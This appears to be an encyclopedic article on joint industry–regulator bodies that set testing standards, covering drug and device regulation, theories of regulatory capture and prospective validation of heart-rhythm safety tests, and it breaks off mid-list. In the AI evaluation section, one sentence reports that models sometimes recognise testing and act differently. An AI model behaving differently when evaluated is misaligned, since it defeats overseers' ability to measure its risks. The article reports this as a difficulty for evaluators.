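# Industry–regulator consortia for AI evaluation standards and the risk of capture

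## What joint industry–regulator bodies do and what capture means

A joint industry–regulator body is an organisation in which regulators and the firms they regulate work together on technical standards, which specify how firms must test a product or how it must perform. A joint body with a membership and a shared research programme is usually called a consortium. Medicine has long had joint bodies. In 1990 the drug regulators and drug makers' associations of the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common rules for testing medicines. Makers of medical devices also sit on standards committees with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2023 governments and AI companies have been setting up similar bodies to work out how to test AI models for safety.

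When firms help write the tests that their own products must pass, the tests can become both better and easier for those firms. A standard might measure the right thing, be ready years earlier than a regulator could have produced it alone, and still happen to suit the equipment that the largest firms already own.

### Why regulators invite firms in

Companies hold most of the knowledge a regulator needs to write a good test. *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (Berman 2011), a draft working paper on ICH and the bodies modelled on it, puts the share of drug development that takes place in industry at 95%. That figure comes from interviews and is closer to an informed impression than a measurement, but nobody seriously disputes that industry does most of the work. According to one of Berman's interviewees, regulators in most countries first hear of a new drug when the company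 applies for approval (the FDA is the exception). Companies keep much of what they learn secret. They can also pay for more scientists than an agency can, and a multinational firm knows better than any single regulator where one country's rules clash with another's.

FDA was also close to financial collapse in the late 1980s, by Berman's account, while AIDS activists and politicians attacked it for approving drugs more slowly than Europe did. Writing standards with industry promised the agency expertise at a lower price, and Berman describes the result as outsourcing.

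Berman found that the European Commission, rather than the drug companies, led the push for ICH, even though common rules would spare companies from repeating the same animal studies and clinical trials for each market. The Commission had just spent years harmonising drug rules among its member states with the European industry association taking part, and it proposed the same arrangement to Washington and Tokyo. FDA was reluctant to talk with industry at all. The industry associations backed the project from the beginning, but some companies cared more about immediate cash flow than long-run savings, and European firms that had fought their way into the closed Japanese market worried about losing their head start there. The regulators invited industry to take part, which counts against the idea that industry designed ICH for its own ends. It doesn't settle much about the guidelines that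 followed, because once inside, the companies could propose topics and help with drafting.

### How an ICH guideline comes to apply

A jointly written text has no force until a regulator acts on it, and what the regulator can still change at that point varies a lot with the kind of text.

Members propose topics for ICH guidelines in an annual cycle. ICH's Management Committee recommends topics, and its Assembly, the body of all members, decides. A small informal group then writes a concept paper that sets the objectives, and an expert working group drafts the guideline. *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols* (Eglovitch, November 2025) reports plans for two new guidelines. One will cover the use of real-world evidence (roughly, health data from outside conventional trials) in regulatory decisions, and the other will cover when makers of near-copies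 of biological drugs need to run trials comparing efficacy.

From there the draft goes through five steps, as ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* describes them:

1. The experts reach consensus on a technical document, and the topic leads in the working group sign it.
2. All ICH members, industry associations included, confirm the consensus (step 2a). The regulators alone then adopt the text as a draft guideline for public consultation (step 2b).
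3. Regulators consult in their own countries or regions, and the working group discusses and consolidates the comments.
4. The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator implements it at home.

Industry is well represented in the drafting. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) may appoint experts to every working group. In September 2024 it had more than 60 experts in place, including two serving as rapporteur, the person who leads a group's work. FDA sends two official representatives to each group. If the rapporteur comes from industry, a regulator serving as chair can call a meeting of regulators only.

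Only regulators vote on adoption, however. ICH dates the decision to give them the final say to 2012, three years before the reform that made it a legal entity. But in 2011 Berman had already described regulators signing the final text alone, though they might send it back for more consultation if an industry party objected strongly. Any influence industry has comes earlier, in the choice of topics, in the drafting, and at step 2a, where its agreement is part of the consensus. Patients' groups and independent scientists generally get to comment at step 3, after the companies have accepted the text. Berman repeats a common complaint in administrative law that a right to comment so late can be just for show.

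The last step leaves a national regulator little room to change the text. FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a staff manual, allows only minor editorial changes when the agency turns an ICH guideline into its own guidance, because anything larger needs new approval from every ICH party. FDA's offices can make significant policy changes to ordinary guidance at the clearance stage, but they have to raise objections to an ICH text while the experts are still drafting it, so the manual sets up internal consultation groups. In the European Union, the medicines committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) turns the text into a European guideline. EMA notes on its ICH page that regulators who adopt a guideline are expected to implement it.

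FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a firm may propose another way of meeting the statute. Few firms would want to, because a company that departs from an ICH guideline has to defend its choice to one agency after another. ICH had 25 members and 41 observers after its November 2025 meeting, according to Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator.

### Consensus standards for devices

Rules for testing medical devices come mostly from standards organisations such as ISO, IEC and ASTM, whose committees work by consensus and usually include manufacturers. Berman traces the US policy of favouring such standards to a White House budget office circular, in force since 1976, that tells federal agencies to use them instead of their own wherever possible. The decisive change for devices came in 1997, when Congress allowed FDA to recognise consensus standards for use in device reviews. FDA (2014) dates the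 first list of recognised standards to February 1998.

Anyone, including a manufacturer, may ask FDA to recognise a standard. FDA answers within 60 days, publishes its reasons, and may recognise all, part or none of the standard. Once FDA recognises a standard, a manufacturer can submit a declaration of conformity, a formal statement that its device meets the standard, and can often omit some of the test documentation FDA would otherwise expect. FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, the page of the office that runs the programme, states that conformity is voluntary unless a regulation incorporates the standard. A manufacturer that does not use the standard must persuade reviewers that its own test is adequate, which takes time and may fail.

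This gives the regulator more power at the final stage than it has under ICH. FDA staff sit on the committees as experts, but FDA can decline to recognise a weak clause without anyone else's consent. It is a separate question how often FDA does this, and whether its reviewers would notice a weakness that the manufacturers on the committee hadn't pointed out.

The EU has a similar system, which uses what are called harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. Once it has published the reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Here too, manufacturers may comply in other ways. FDA's *Recognition of Standards and Withdrawal*, a guidance document, describes adherence to such standards as one optional way of meeting the EU's safety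 and performance requirements for devices.

In the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which sits above the committees, regulators from different countries try to align their device rules. The forum also publishes recommendations on how to write standards that regulators can use. Regulators run it, but its predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force, had industry associations as members and, as Berman shows, copied its structure from ICH.

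### Methods that a regulator qualifies

A consortium can also give a regulator a method and the evidence for it, rather than a set of rules. Suppose several drug companies each have animal data suggesting that a protein in urine gives early warning of organ damage. No single company has enough data to convince a regulator, and none has much reason to pay for a study that would help its competitors just as much. If the companies pool their data, the consortium can ask the regulator for qualification, a formal decision that developers may rely on the measurement for a stated purpose in any drug programme.

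To make the request at FDA, the group submits a letter of intent, then a plan for the studies still needed, then the full package of evidence. Congress wrote this procedure into law in 2016. Qualification covers only the stated purpose, which FDA calls the context of use. If a marker is qualified for detecting damage in rats, the group must submit more data to have it qualified for monitoring patients. Once FDA has qualified a method, its reviewers don't reconsider whether it works for that purpose each time a company uses it. EMA runs a comparable procedure. Nobody has to use a qualified method, so qualification is less binding than a guideline, but it does influence what later becomes normal practice.

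Two American organisations do much of this work. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit founded in Arizona in 2005, runs consortia in which drug companies share data and regulators' scientists take part. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium, founded in 2012, brings together device makers, the FDA and others to develop methods, including computer models, for evaluating devices.

### AI safety evaluations

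A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves in harmful ways. An evaluator might ask a model for help with the difficult steps of making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or see whether it breaks into a simulated computer network. No settled standard exists for such tests, partly because the field is young. Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries (which tools the model gets, how much computing time, how clever the prompts are), so a low score can mean that the model is harmless or that the tester didn't try hard enough. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may act differently as a result. New models arrive every few months and soon do well on tests that were difficult for earlier ones. The biggest problem is probably that evaluators have no real outcomes against which to check tests for the worst harms. A toxicologist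 can compare an animal study with what later happened to patients, but there is no set of AI catastrophes to compare with evaluation scores. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold the models, the computing power and much of the expertise, so a government testing office such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs them for roughly the reasons that drug regulators needed drug companies in 1990.

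### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulation as captured when the regulated firms intentionally act to turn it away from the public interest and towards their own, and it repeatedly shifts that way as a result. This is much stricter than common usage, which often applies the word to any rule an industry likes. Anyone who claims capture should therefore have an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards industry, and evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

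Each of these is difficult for a technical standard. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests identifying the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This helps up to a point, but a drug law that requires safety and effectiveness doesn't specify how many weeks an animal study should last.

Intent is the hardest part of capture to prove, and claims of capture very often skip it. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but it shows only that one interested observer expected it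 to be. Later economists, following George Stigler, went further and inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes money, so someone always gains. Carpenter and Moss regard US airline regulation before the 1980s as probably the closest thing to a complete demonstration of capture, but even there they find proof of the industry's intent elusive.

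Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. Capture can also move a standard in opposite directions. Firms may want a test that is cheap and easy to pass, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, or established firms may want one so expensive that newcomers can't afford it. Someone who checks only whether standards became laxer will miss the second kind.

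Four other things can make a standard look captured when it isn't. To help distinguish them, suppose a committee of regulators and manufacturers requires implantable heart pumps to run for 30 days on a test bench, and it later turns out that one company's pumps tend to fail after 60 days.

The committee may have made an honest error, with both its members and the manufacturers in the room misreading data that pointed to late failures. Or it may have lacked knowledge, because nobody had run a pump for longer than a month. It may also have struck a legitimate compromise. Everyone knew that a 30-day test would miss some faults, but the regulators openly accepted that risk because a longer test would have kept the pump from patients who were dying without it. Finally, the committee may have chosen an expensive test bench because it was the only accurate one. The two oldest manufacturers already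 own that bench, while a start-up now struggles to get its pump tested, so the incumbents gained an advantage that nobody sought.

It would be capture if the company knew, or strongly suspected, that its pumps failed after 60 days, argued for a 30-day test so that the failures would not show, and got its way. The written standard would be identical in each of these versions. To tell them apart, an investigator needs drafts, minutes, internal test results, or at least a record of who argued for what, which joint bodies do not always publish. Carpenter and Moss (2013) argue in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that many studies find agency decisions match what industry wanted, but few can rule out that the public's and the industry's interests coincided, or that the agency had good reason to give weight to the firms' views.

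Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that such a strict test will miss some real capture. They accept this because they think false alarms are currently far more common. That may be right for regulation at large, but in a joint body, capture is unusually hard to distinguish from mere lack of knowledge, because the regulator is there partly to learn what the firms know. If the pump maker had run the longer test in its own laboratory and not disclosed the result, the regulators on the committee would sincerely have believed that no such data existed.

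## Why a joint body might raise a standard or bend it

The crudest way for a firm to bend a standard is to hide a bad test result, as when a pump maker keeps one to itself. Firms can also bend standards openly, because they care more about the wording than anyone else does or because they can afford to comply with a rule that would ruin a smaller competitor. The argument for letting firms help write standards rests on some of the same facts about who has knowledge and money.

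### Who takes the trouble to turn up

In 1971 Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but most people now associate the idea with him.

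Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no company has. He argued that established firms with political influence tend to prefer rules that control who may enter the market over cash subsidies, because cash attracts new firms that then want a share. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least 5 billion dollars a year in higher prices. The oil industry would have been equally happy with 2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

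Voters put up with this because each loses so little. Five billion dollars spread over roughly 200 million Americans came to about 25 dollars each, not enough to make anyone study oil policy. For the oil companies, the 5 billion was enough to pay for the election of a friendlier politician. A politician also can't build a career on the gratitude of everyone slightly harmed by oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, because most of those people don't know about the harm. Companies have a similar problem, since a firm that contributes nothing to lobbying still benefits from the result (economists call this free riding). Stigler guessed that industries with a few large firms would overcome it more easily.

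Some of Stigler's evidence concerns a technical standard, the weight limits that every American state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Stigler compared the limits with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail journey and the quality of the roads. For four-wheel trucks, all three were related to the limits in the way he expected, and together they explained half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained only a quarter. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, a difference that is hard to explain on engineering grounds. His other test, on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, gave weaker results, which he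 admitted were not robust.

Stigler was writing about legislatures, where industries offer politicians votes and campaign money. Members of a working group deciding how long an animal study should last don't run for election, but the incentive to take part is still lopsided. A favourable clause would noticeably improve the finances of a handful of firms, while the future patients it might hurt don't yet know they will be affected and have nobody reviewing drafts on their behalf.

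Stigler qualified his own theory by arguing that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. A committee that works by consensus could similarly protect a small manufacturer that can spare an engineer to sit on it.

### Too much to read

Firms can also get their way without votes or favours, by supplying more information than anyone else can handle. Wagner (2010) calls this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*.

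US agencies must consider everything anyone sends them about a proposed rule, with no limit on length. Appeal courts, by contrast, cap the number of pages in a brief, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time. A company with good lawyers and engineers therefore has an incentive to keep sending agencies letters, memoranda, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration. A public-interest group has to read all of it to find the few points that matter. As the argument gets more technical, the group also finds it harder to explain to its donors why the rule is important, so its costs rise while its income from the issue falls. Eventually it drops out. Agency staff then have a record that comes almost entirely from industry, and if anyone sues them, it will probably be industry too. They may resist on some points but are likely to give way on others.

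Older theories of capture depended on an official who wanted a job or a contribution, but information capture works even on honest officials who are determined to resist it. Wagner adds that it can happen even when firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone, because the process rewards whoever has the resources to stay in it. Carpenter and Moss disagree, because they define capture as intentional. By their definition, an unplanned excess of paperwork isn't capture, even though it leaves the public with the same skewed rule.

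Wagner's main examples are pollution and toxics rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where anybody can comment. In a joint body, a small group of experts drafts the standard, and it isn't obvious whether this makes the problem better or worse. The experts might cut the padding before an outsider sees it. Or the outsider might receive a finished technical document after years of discussion and have to work out alone why each number is there. ICH's public consultation, which comes after the companies have accepted the text, looks more like the second case.

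One of Wagner's remedies is to set the dominant companies against each other, so that competition cuts through the excess. This should suit a joint body, whose members are rivals and know the weak points in each other's data. But requiring all members to agree on a text probably weakens this rivalry, because a company that attacks a competitor's favourite clause may lose its own.

### Rules that cost rivals more

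Stigler mostly treats an industry as a bloc, but the firms on a standards committee also compete with one another. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors enough. The paper compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to ruin a smaller one and benefits only later, if ever. Raising a rival's costs can pay off immediately, even if the rival survives, because the rival produces less and prices go up. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

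In their model a dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. The dominant firm gains if, at its existing output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Where the measure leaves customers' demand unchanged, the condition is:

$$\frac{\Delta AC_D}{\Delta MC_F} < \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_S}}$$

The left-hand side is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost divided by the rise in what it costs the small firms to make one more unit. On the right-hand side, $\sigma$ is the dominant firm's market share, $\varepsilon$ measures how readily customers stop buying when the price rises, and $\varepsilon_S$ measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_S$ is 1, the right-hand side is about 0.44. The dominant firm then gains from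 any rule that raises its average cost by less than 44 cents for each dollar it adds to the small firms' cost of making one more unit.

A test that every new product must pass doesn't quite fit this condition, because it costs the same whether the developer serves ten customers or ten million and so adds nothing to the cost of one more unit. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can gain from a rise in such fixed costs, even if its own rise at least as much as its rivals', provided that the increase drives out a competitor or keeps one from entering. The firm that gains may even be less efficient than the one it excludes. The proof covers markets in which each remaining firm gains more from losing a competitor when fewer are left (going from three firms to two helps more than going from four to three). Most standard models of competition between a few firms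 have this property.

Suppose that regulators require a suite of safety tests costing 20 million dollars for every new AI model. Testing one model would cost Firm A, with annual sales of 10 billion dollars, 0.2 percent of those sales, while it would cost Firm B, with annual sales of 50 million, 40 percent.

| Releases per year | Cost of tests | Share of A's sales | Share of B's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
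| 1 | 20 million dollars | 0.2% | 40% |
| 2 | 40 million dollars | 0.4% | 80% |
| 4 | 80 million dollars | 0.8% | 160% |

B might survive for a while on investors' money, but its profits could hardly cover a bill of 40% of its sales. Ignoring any safety benefit and assuming one release a year, A prefers the rule if B's absence is worth more than $20 million a year to A.

Winning B's existing customers wouldn't justify the expense of the tests for A. Even if A took over all of B's sales, it would have to keep 40 cents of every dollar as profit just to break even. The effect on prices matters more. If competition from B keeps A's prices more than 0.2% lower than they would otherwise be, A gains more from removing that competition than it spends on the tests, because 0.2% of A's 10 billion dollars in sales is 20 million. A may also worry that B will grow. If there is a 5% chance that B will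 take a billion dollars a year of A's sales, on which A makes a profit of 50%, then A's expected loss is 25 million dollars a year, which is more than the tests cost.

If A already spends $18 million per release on the same tests, the rule adds only $2 million to its costs, and A gains if B's absence lets it raise prices by more than 0.02%. A large firm therefore has a strong reason to want its in-house tests adopted as the standard, even when it believes they are the best available.

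A's preference reverses if every other developer is as large as A. The tests then drive nobody out, so each firm pays 20 million dollars for no commercial gain, and all of them would like a cheaper suite. A would also want a suite that is easier to pass if its own models might fail. If a new model would earn A 200 million dollars a month in profit, a failure that delays it by two months costs A 400 million, twenty times the price of the tests.

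A "strict" standard can mean one that is expensive to run or one that is hard to pass, so a firm can want a standard to be stricter in one way and laxer in the other. Firm A would do best with a test that is very expensive and that its own models are sure to pass. Someone who judged such a standard by its cost or page count would think it rigorous.

Who sits on the committee probably affects whether it favors lighter or costlier rules. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms find it easier to unite behind lighter rules, which save all of them money, than behind barriers to entry, which help some firms and hurt others. That seems right for a committee that includes small firms, but if only the largest firms attend, the firms that a costly rule would hurt aren't there to object.

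A rule that favours large firms may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a reassessment of Stigler by the economist Sam Peltzman, who gives drug regulation as an example. Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it far more easily than small ones, but few people would want to do without the proof. Peltzman makes a similar point about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer and led many small banks to leave the market. In the invented example, we can infer from B's 40% that the rule is hard on small firms, but not whether the tests catch dangerous models or whether A had anything to do with the rule.

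Dickinson (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion for AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape any rules written specifically for their technology, for Stigler's reasons, so he would mostly rely on courts applying general law on harm, fraud and contracts. But courts may not avoid the problem, since Hviid and Olczak include vexatious lawsuits among the ways a firm can raise its rivals' fixed costs. Studies of AI companies' lobbying can test whether they do shape the rules as Dickinson expects.

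### Favouring familiar firms without capture

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model to test whether one can safely infer a regulation's purpose from who benefits, as Stigler did. No firm in the model had political influence or an advantage in quality, but larger and older firms still got their products approved faster.

The regulator in the model resembles the FDA. It revises its estimate of how dangerous a drug is as trial results come in. If it approves a drug that turns out to harm people, its reputation suffers, and withdrawing the drug doesn't repair the damage. Waiting gives it more information but draws complaints from patients who want the drug. Its best policy is to approve a drug once the estimated danger falls below a threshold, and to set that threshold lower while it is still very uncertain.

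This helps firms that the regulator knows. An agency that has handled twenty applications from a company has a fair idea of how careful the company is, but it knows nothing about a first-time applicant. With less uncertainty to resolve, it approves the familiar company's product sooner. Carpenter proves that even a familiar firm with a below-average reputation for safety can get faster approval than an unknown firm with identical trial results, as long as its reputation isn't too bad and the decision comes early enough.

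The first drug for a disease also has an advantage, because the patients who press hardest for approval are those with no treatment. Suppose the first drug cures 40% of patients. A better drug, with a cure rate of 60%, would then cure 60% of those who are left, or 36% of the original number. The agency therefore has less reason to hurry with the second drug, even though it is better. (The percentages are invented, and Carpenter's full formula also accounts for drugs the agency expects later.) Large companies often reach a new disease first, so they benefit most.

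Some of the model's predictions differ from those of capture. If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink, and perhaps disappear, among firms with the same number of past applications. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients have organised, whereas under capture it would depend on how well companies have. Carpenter adds that the model's mechanisms and capture can work together, since a firm with political influence gains even more from arriving early.

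The model describes product approval rather than standard-setting, and it takes the flow of applications as given, whereas real companies consider the regulator's standards when deciding what to submit. But something similar could easily happen on a committee. After five years in a working group with the same company's toxicologists, a regulator's scientists will probably trust that company's data more than a stranger's. That trust may be justified, or it may reflect what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry without noticing it. An outsider would struggle to tell which. Carpenter and Moss insist that anyone who alleges cultural capture needs the same evidence as for any other kind of capture, including evidence that the firms set out to achieve it.

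### What a joint body can add

If uncertainty holds unknown firms back, a good shared test should help them. In Carpenter's model, the regulator combines its prior beliefs about a product with evidence from trials. Suppose it starts twice as uncertain about a newcomer's product as about a familiar firm's (a variance of 2 against 1, again with invented figures). After weak evidence with a precision of 1, its remaining uncertainty about the newcomer is still a third higher. If the evidence is nine times as precise, the difference is only 5%, so a test that regulators trust removes most of the advantage of being familiar.

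That doesn't guarantee faster reviews, since noisy results sometimes cross the approval threshold sooner by luck. The newcomer also has to afford the test, and even a precise test won't help it if it costs 40% of its sales. Only records of who entered the market, and how quickly, can show which effect is larger.

Suppose a test costs $30 million to develop and would be worth $5 million to each of ten companies. No company will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $50 million. Economists call such a test a public good, because one firm's use of it leaves just as much for the others and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. If the ten companies split the cost, each pays $3 million and gains $5 million. A consortium solves the same free-rider problem that Stigler saw in lobbying. Once the companies have set up an office and a budget to develop the test, they can use them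 to lobby as well.

A government could pay for the study out of taxes, but it would still need the companies' data. If a dangerous fault occurs in one case out of a thousand and each of ten companies has records of 500 cases, the chance that a given company has never seen the fault is about 61%. Pooling all 5,000 cases reduces the chance of missing it to below 1%.

A company has little reason to publish its 500 cases on its own. If the fault is among them, competitors and lawyers will use it against the company, while rivals that published nothing will appear to have no faults. When several companies pool their records anonymously, none of them stands out, and each learns from the others' cases. But the pool contains only what the members choose to contribute. A pump maker could submit its results from the first 30 days and withhold the rest. Pooling therefore works best when the regulator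 can inspect the original records, or at least punish a company that leaves some out.

### How to tell whether a standard was captured

This theory supplies plenty of motives, but Carpenter and Moss warn against treating a motive as proof. They compare it to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days before the killing. The police have reason to investigate the son, but they don't yet have a case against him.

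They call their three-part test the gold standard. It requires a scholar to state the public interest in a way that could be proved wrong, show a shift away from it, and show that deliberate industry action was behind the shift. A scholar who can't meet one of these requirements may still have something to report, but should be careful about how much it establishes.

The test is designed to establish capture, so it leaves out the unplanned distortion that Wagner describes, and it gives no credit to a joint body for a standard that improved. The following questions cover those as well:

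1. What was the standard meant to protect people from, and can that be stated without looking at which firms gained?
2. Did the text move away from that purpose, compared with an earlier draft, another country's rule or what independent scientists advised?
3. Did the test become cheaper or more expensive, and did it catch more problems or fewer?
4. Who argued for the change, what did they know at the time, and would it have happened without them?
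5. Would an honest error, missing knowledge, an open compromise or the regulator's familiarity with certain firms explain the result equally well?
6. What did the joint body provide that the regulator could not have obtained alone, and how much sooner?

A dispute about cotton dust shows how to apply the questions. US rules limit how much cotton dust workers may breathe. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it. He presumed that they now liked it because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms would also have stayed quiet because of inertia, public support for the rule, or the difficulty of changing any rule in American politics. Viscusi's remark identifies a motive and a cost to newcomers, which bears on part of the third question. It doesn't show that the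 limit moved away from protecting workers, or that any firm pressed the regulator to keep it. A case for capture would need evidence of both.

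## Prospective tests of proposed standards in drug safety

Arguments over whether a rule serves the public, like the one about cotton dust, can last decades if nobody tests the rule. Drug regulators and companies have sometimes tested a proposed standard before adopting it. They agree in advance what it has to achieve, try it on drugs whose effects are already known or soon will be, and publish how often it was right. A company can still argue for a weak test, but it will struggle to persuade others once the published results show that the test missed a dangerous drug.

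Prospective tests are the strongest evidence that joint bodies can produce rigorous standards. Two of them evaluated ways of testing whether drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, and a third evaluated a proposal to drop a long cancer study in rats. Another examined a set of markers for kidney damage, although the companies had often collected the data for other purposes and the regulators had to correct for its weaknesses afterwards.

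### A smaller study of heart rhythm

The QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG) runs from the start of the electrical signal in the heart's main pumping chambers until they have recharged for the next beat. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which occasionally leads to torsade de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that can be fatal. Companies withdrew several drugs for this reason in the 1990s, and ICH adopted two guidelines in response in 2005. S7B covers tests in cells and animals, especially tests of whether a drug blocks the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as they recharge. E14 covers tests in people.

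E14 called for most new drugs to undergo a dedicated trial, known as a thorough QT study. *FDA's insights*, a 2025 paper by agency staff, describes its main components. Healthy volunteers receive the new drug, a placebo, and a drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, such as the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the trial fails to detect the known drug's effect, it can't reliably rule out an effect of the new drug. The researchers compare the new drug with the placebo at each time point after the dose, and the new drug passes only if they can rule out an average increase of 10 milliseconds or more at all of them.

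A chance result at a single time point can make a harmless drug fail. The trials were expensive, and although they were good at catching drugs that lengthen the QT interval, they also led to warnings on the labels of some drugs for which there was no evidence that they cause arrhythmias.

In the first human trials of every new drug, companies already give it to small groups of volunteers at increasing doses. If they also record ECGs, they can plot the change in the QT interval against the drug's concentration in the blood. Measurements at all doses then help to fit a single line, so a handful of people might be enough. Two consortia, the IQ Consortium of drug companies and the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium, set up a study with the FDA to test this. The abstract of *The IQ-CSRC Prospective Clinical Phase 1 Study*, which set out the plan beforehand, describes a study "demonstrating that"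 the thorough QT study could be replaced. The sponsors obviously hoped for that result, but they had agreed the drugs, doses and methods of analysis with the FDA in advance.

Darpo, Benson and colleagues (2015) reported the outcome of a trial in 20 healthy volunteers in *Results From the IQ-CSRC Prospective Study*. Each volunteer took part in three treatment periods, so that nine people received each drug and six received placebo. Five of the six drugs (ondansetron, quinine, dolasetron, moxifloxacin and dofetilide) were known to lengthen the QT interval, and the sixth, the allergy drug levocetirizine, was known not to. The volunteers took a lower dose on the first day and usually a higher one on the second.

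For each of the five positive drugs, the study had to find a statistically significant rise in the QT interval with concentration. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the effect also had to exceed 10 milliseconds at the concentrations the lower dose produced. For levocetirizine, the upper end had to stay below 10 milliseconds even at the higher dose. All six drugs met their criteria. On the first day, the largest average effect was between 10 and 15 milliseconds for four of the positive drugs and 6.5 milliseconds for dolasetron. For levocetirizine, it was 1.8 milliseconds on the first day and 3.1 on the second.

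The dolasetron result shows that one of these criteria was easier to meet than it looks. Smaller and noisier studies have wider confidence intervals, so the upper end passes 10 milliseconds more easily. This is appropriate for safety, because uncertainty counts against the drug, but it means that a poor study could also have "detected" the positive drugs on this criterion. The significant slope and the negative result for levocetirizine are harder to get by chance, but levocetirizine was the only negative drug tested.

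Researchers also simulated 25,000 small studies using data from five full trials. With nine people on the drug and six on placebo, the small studies missed moxifloxacin's effect about 1% of the time in two of its three datasets and about 5% of the time in the third. The effect of the antifungal ketoconazole had peaked at 7.6 milliseconds in its full trial, and the small studies missed it 25 to 30% of the time. So the new method is reliable for effects above 10 milliseconds but considerably less reliable just below that.

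Regulators responded quickly. By January 2015, the FDA had already begun to exempt companies from thorough QT studies on the basis of such data, according to IQ Consortium's *IQ QTc Working Group Completion* (2015). Later that year, ICH revised the official questions and answers that accompany E14. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* reports that the revision made concentration analysis a primary method that could substitute for the large trial. AbbVie, for example, used the method for its arthritis drug upadacitinib. The company's early trials had no moxifloxacin group, so Mohamed, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Early Clinical Trial Data to Support Thorough QT Study Waiver*, showed instead that the trials' ECGs could detect the slight shortening of the QT interval that follows a meal.

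The FDA reviewed 34% fewer thorough QT studies over the period from 2016 to 2024, according to *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework*, a 2026 paper. It also describes an EMA review of 110 requests for advice on QT questions. In 81% of them, the company wanted to skip the thorough study. EMA endorsed 70% of those requests, endorsed a further 9% with conditions, and refused the rest, so the exemption isn't a formality. Common reasons for refusal were that the drug levels in volunteers' blood hadn't been far enough above those expected in patients, or that the data had gaps. These figures measure how widely companies use the method and don't show whether more dangerous drugs now reach patients.

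### A computer model of a heart cell

Both the thorough QT study and its cheaper replacement measure the QT interval, which is an imperfect guide to the arrhythmia. A drug that blocks only the hERG channel delays the cell's recharging and can be dangerous, but one that also blocks the calcium or sodium currents flowing into the cell may lengthen the QT interval with much less risk, because the effects partly cancel out. *Electrocardiographic Biomarkers for Detection of Drug-Induced Late Sodium Current Block* points out that the IQ-CSRC method can't distinguish these two kinds of drug. Companies have a commercial interest in the distinction, since they may abandon a useful compound just because it blocks hERG.

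The Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), a programme involving regulators, companies and academics, tried to predict the arrhythmia directly. Laboratories measure how strongly a drug blocks several channels, and a computer model of a human heart cell then calculates how the combined effects would change a heartbeat. Li, Ridder and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction*, describe how the programme tested the model:

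1. A team of cardiologists and electrophysiologists chose 28 drugs, sorted them into high, intermediate and low risk of torsade, and assigned 12 for training and 16 for validation.
2. A panel of modelling experts chose an existing heart-cell model as the starting point.
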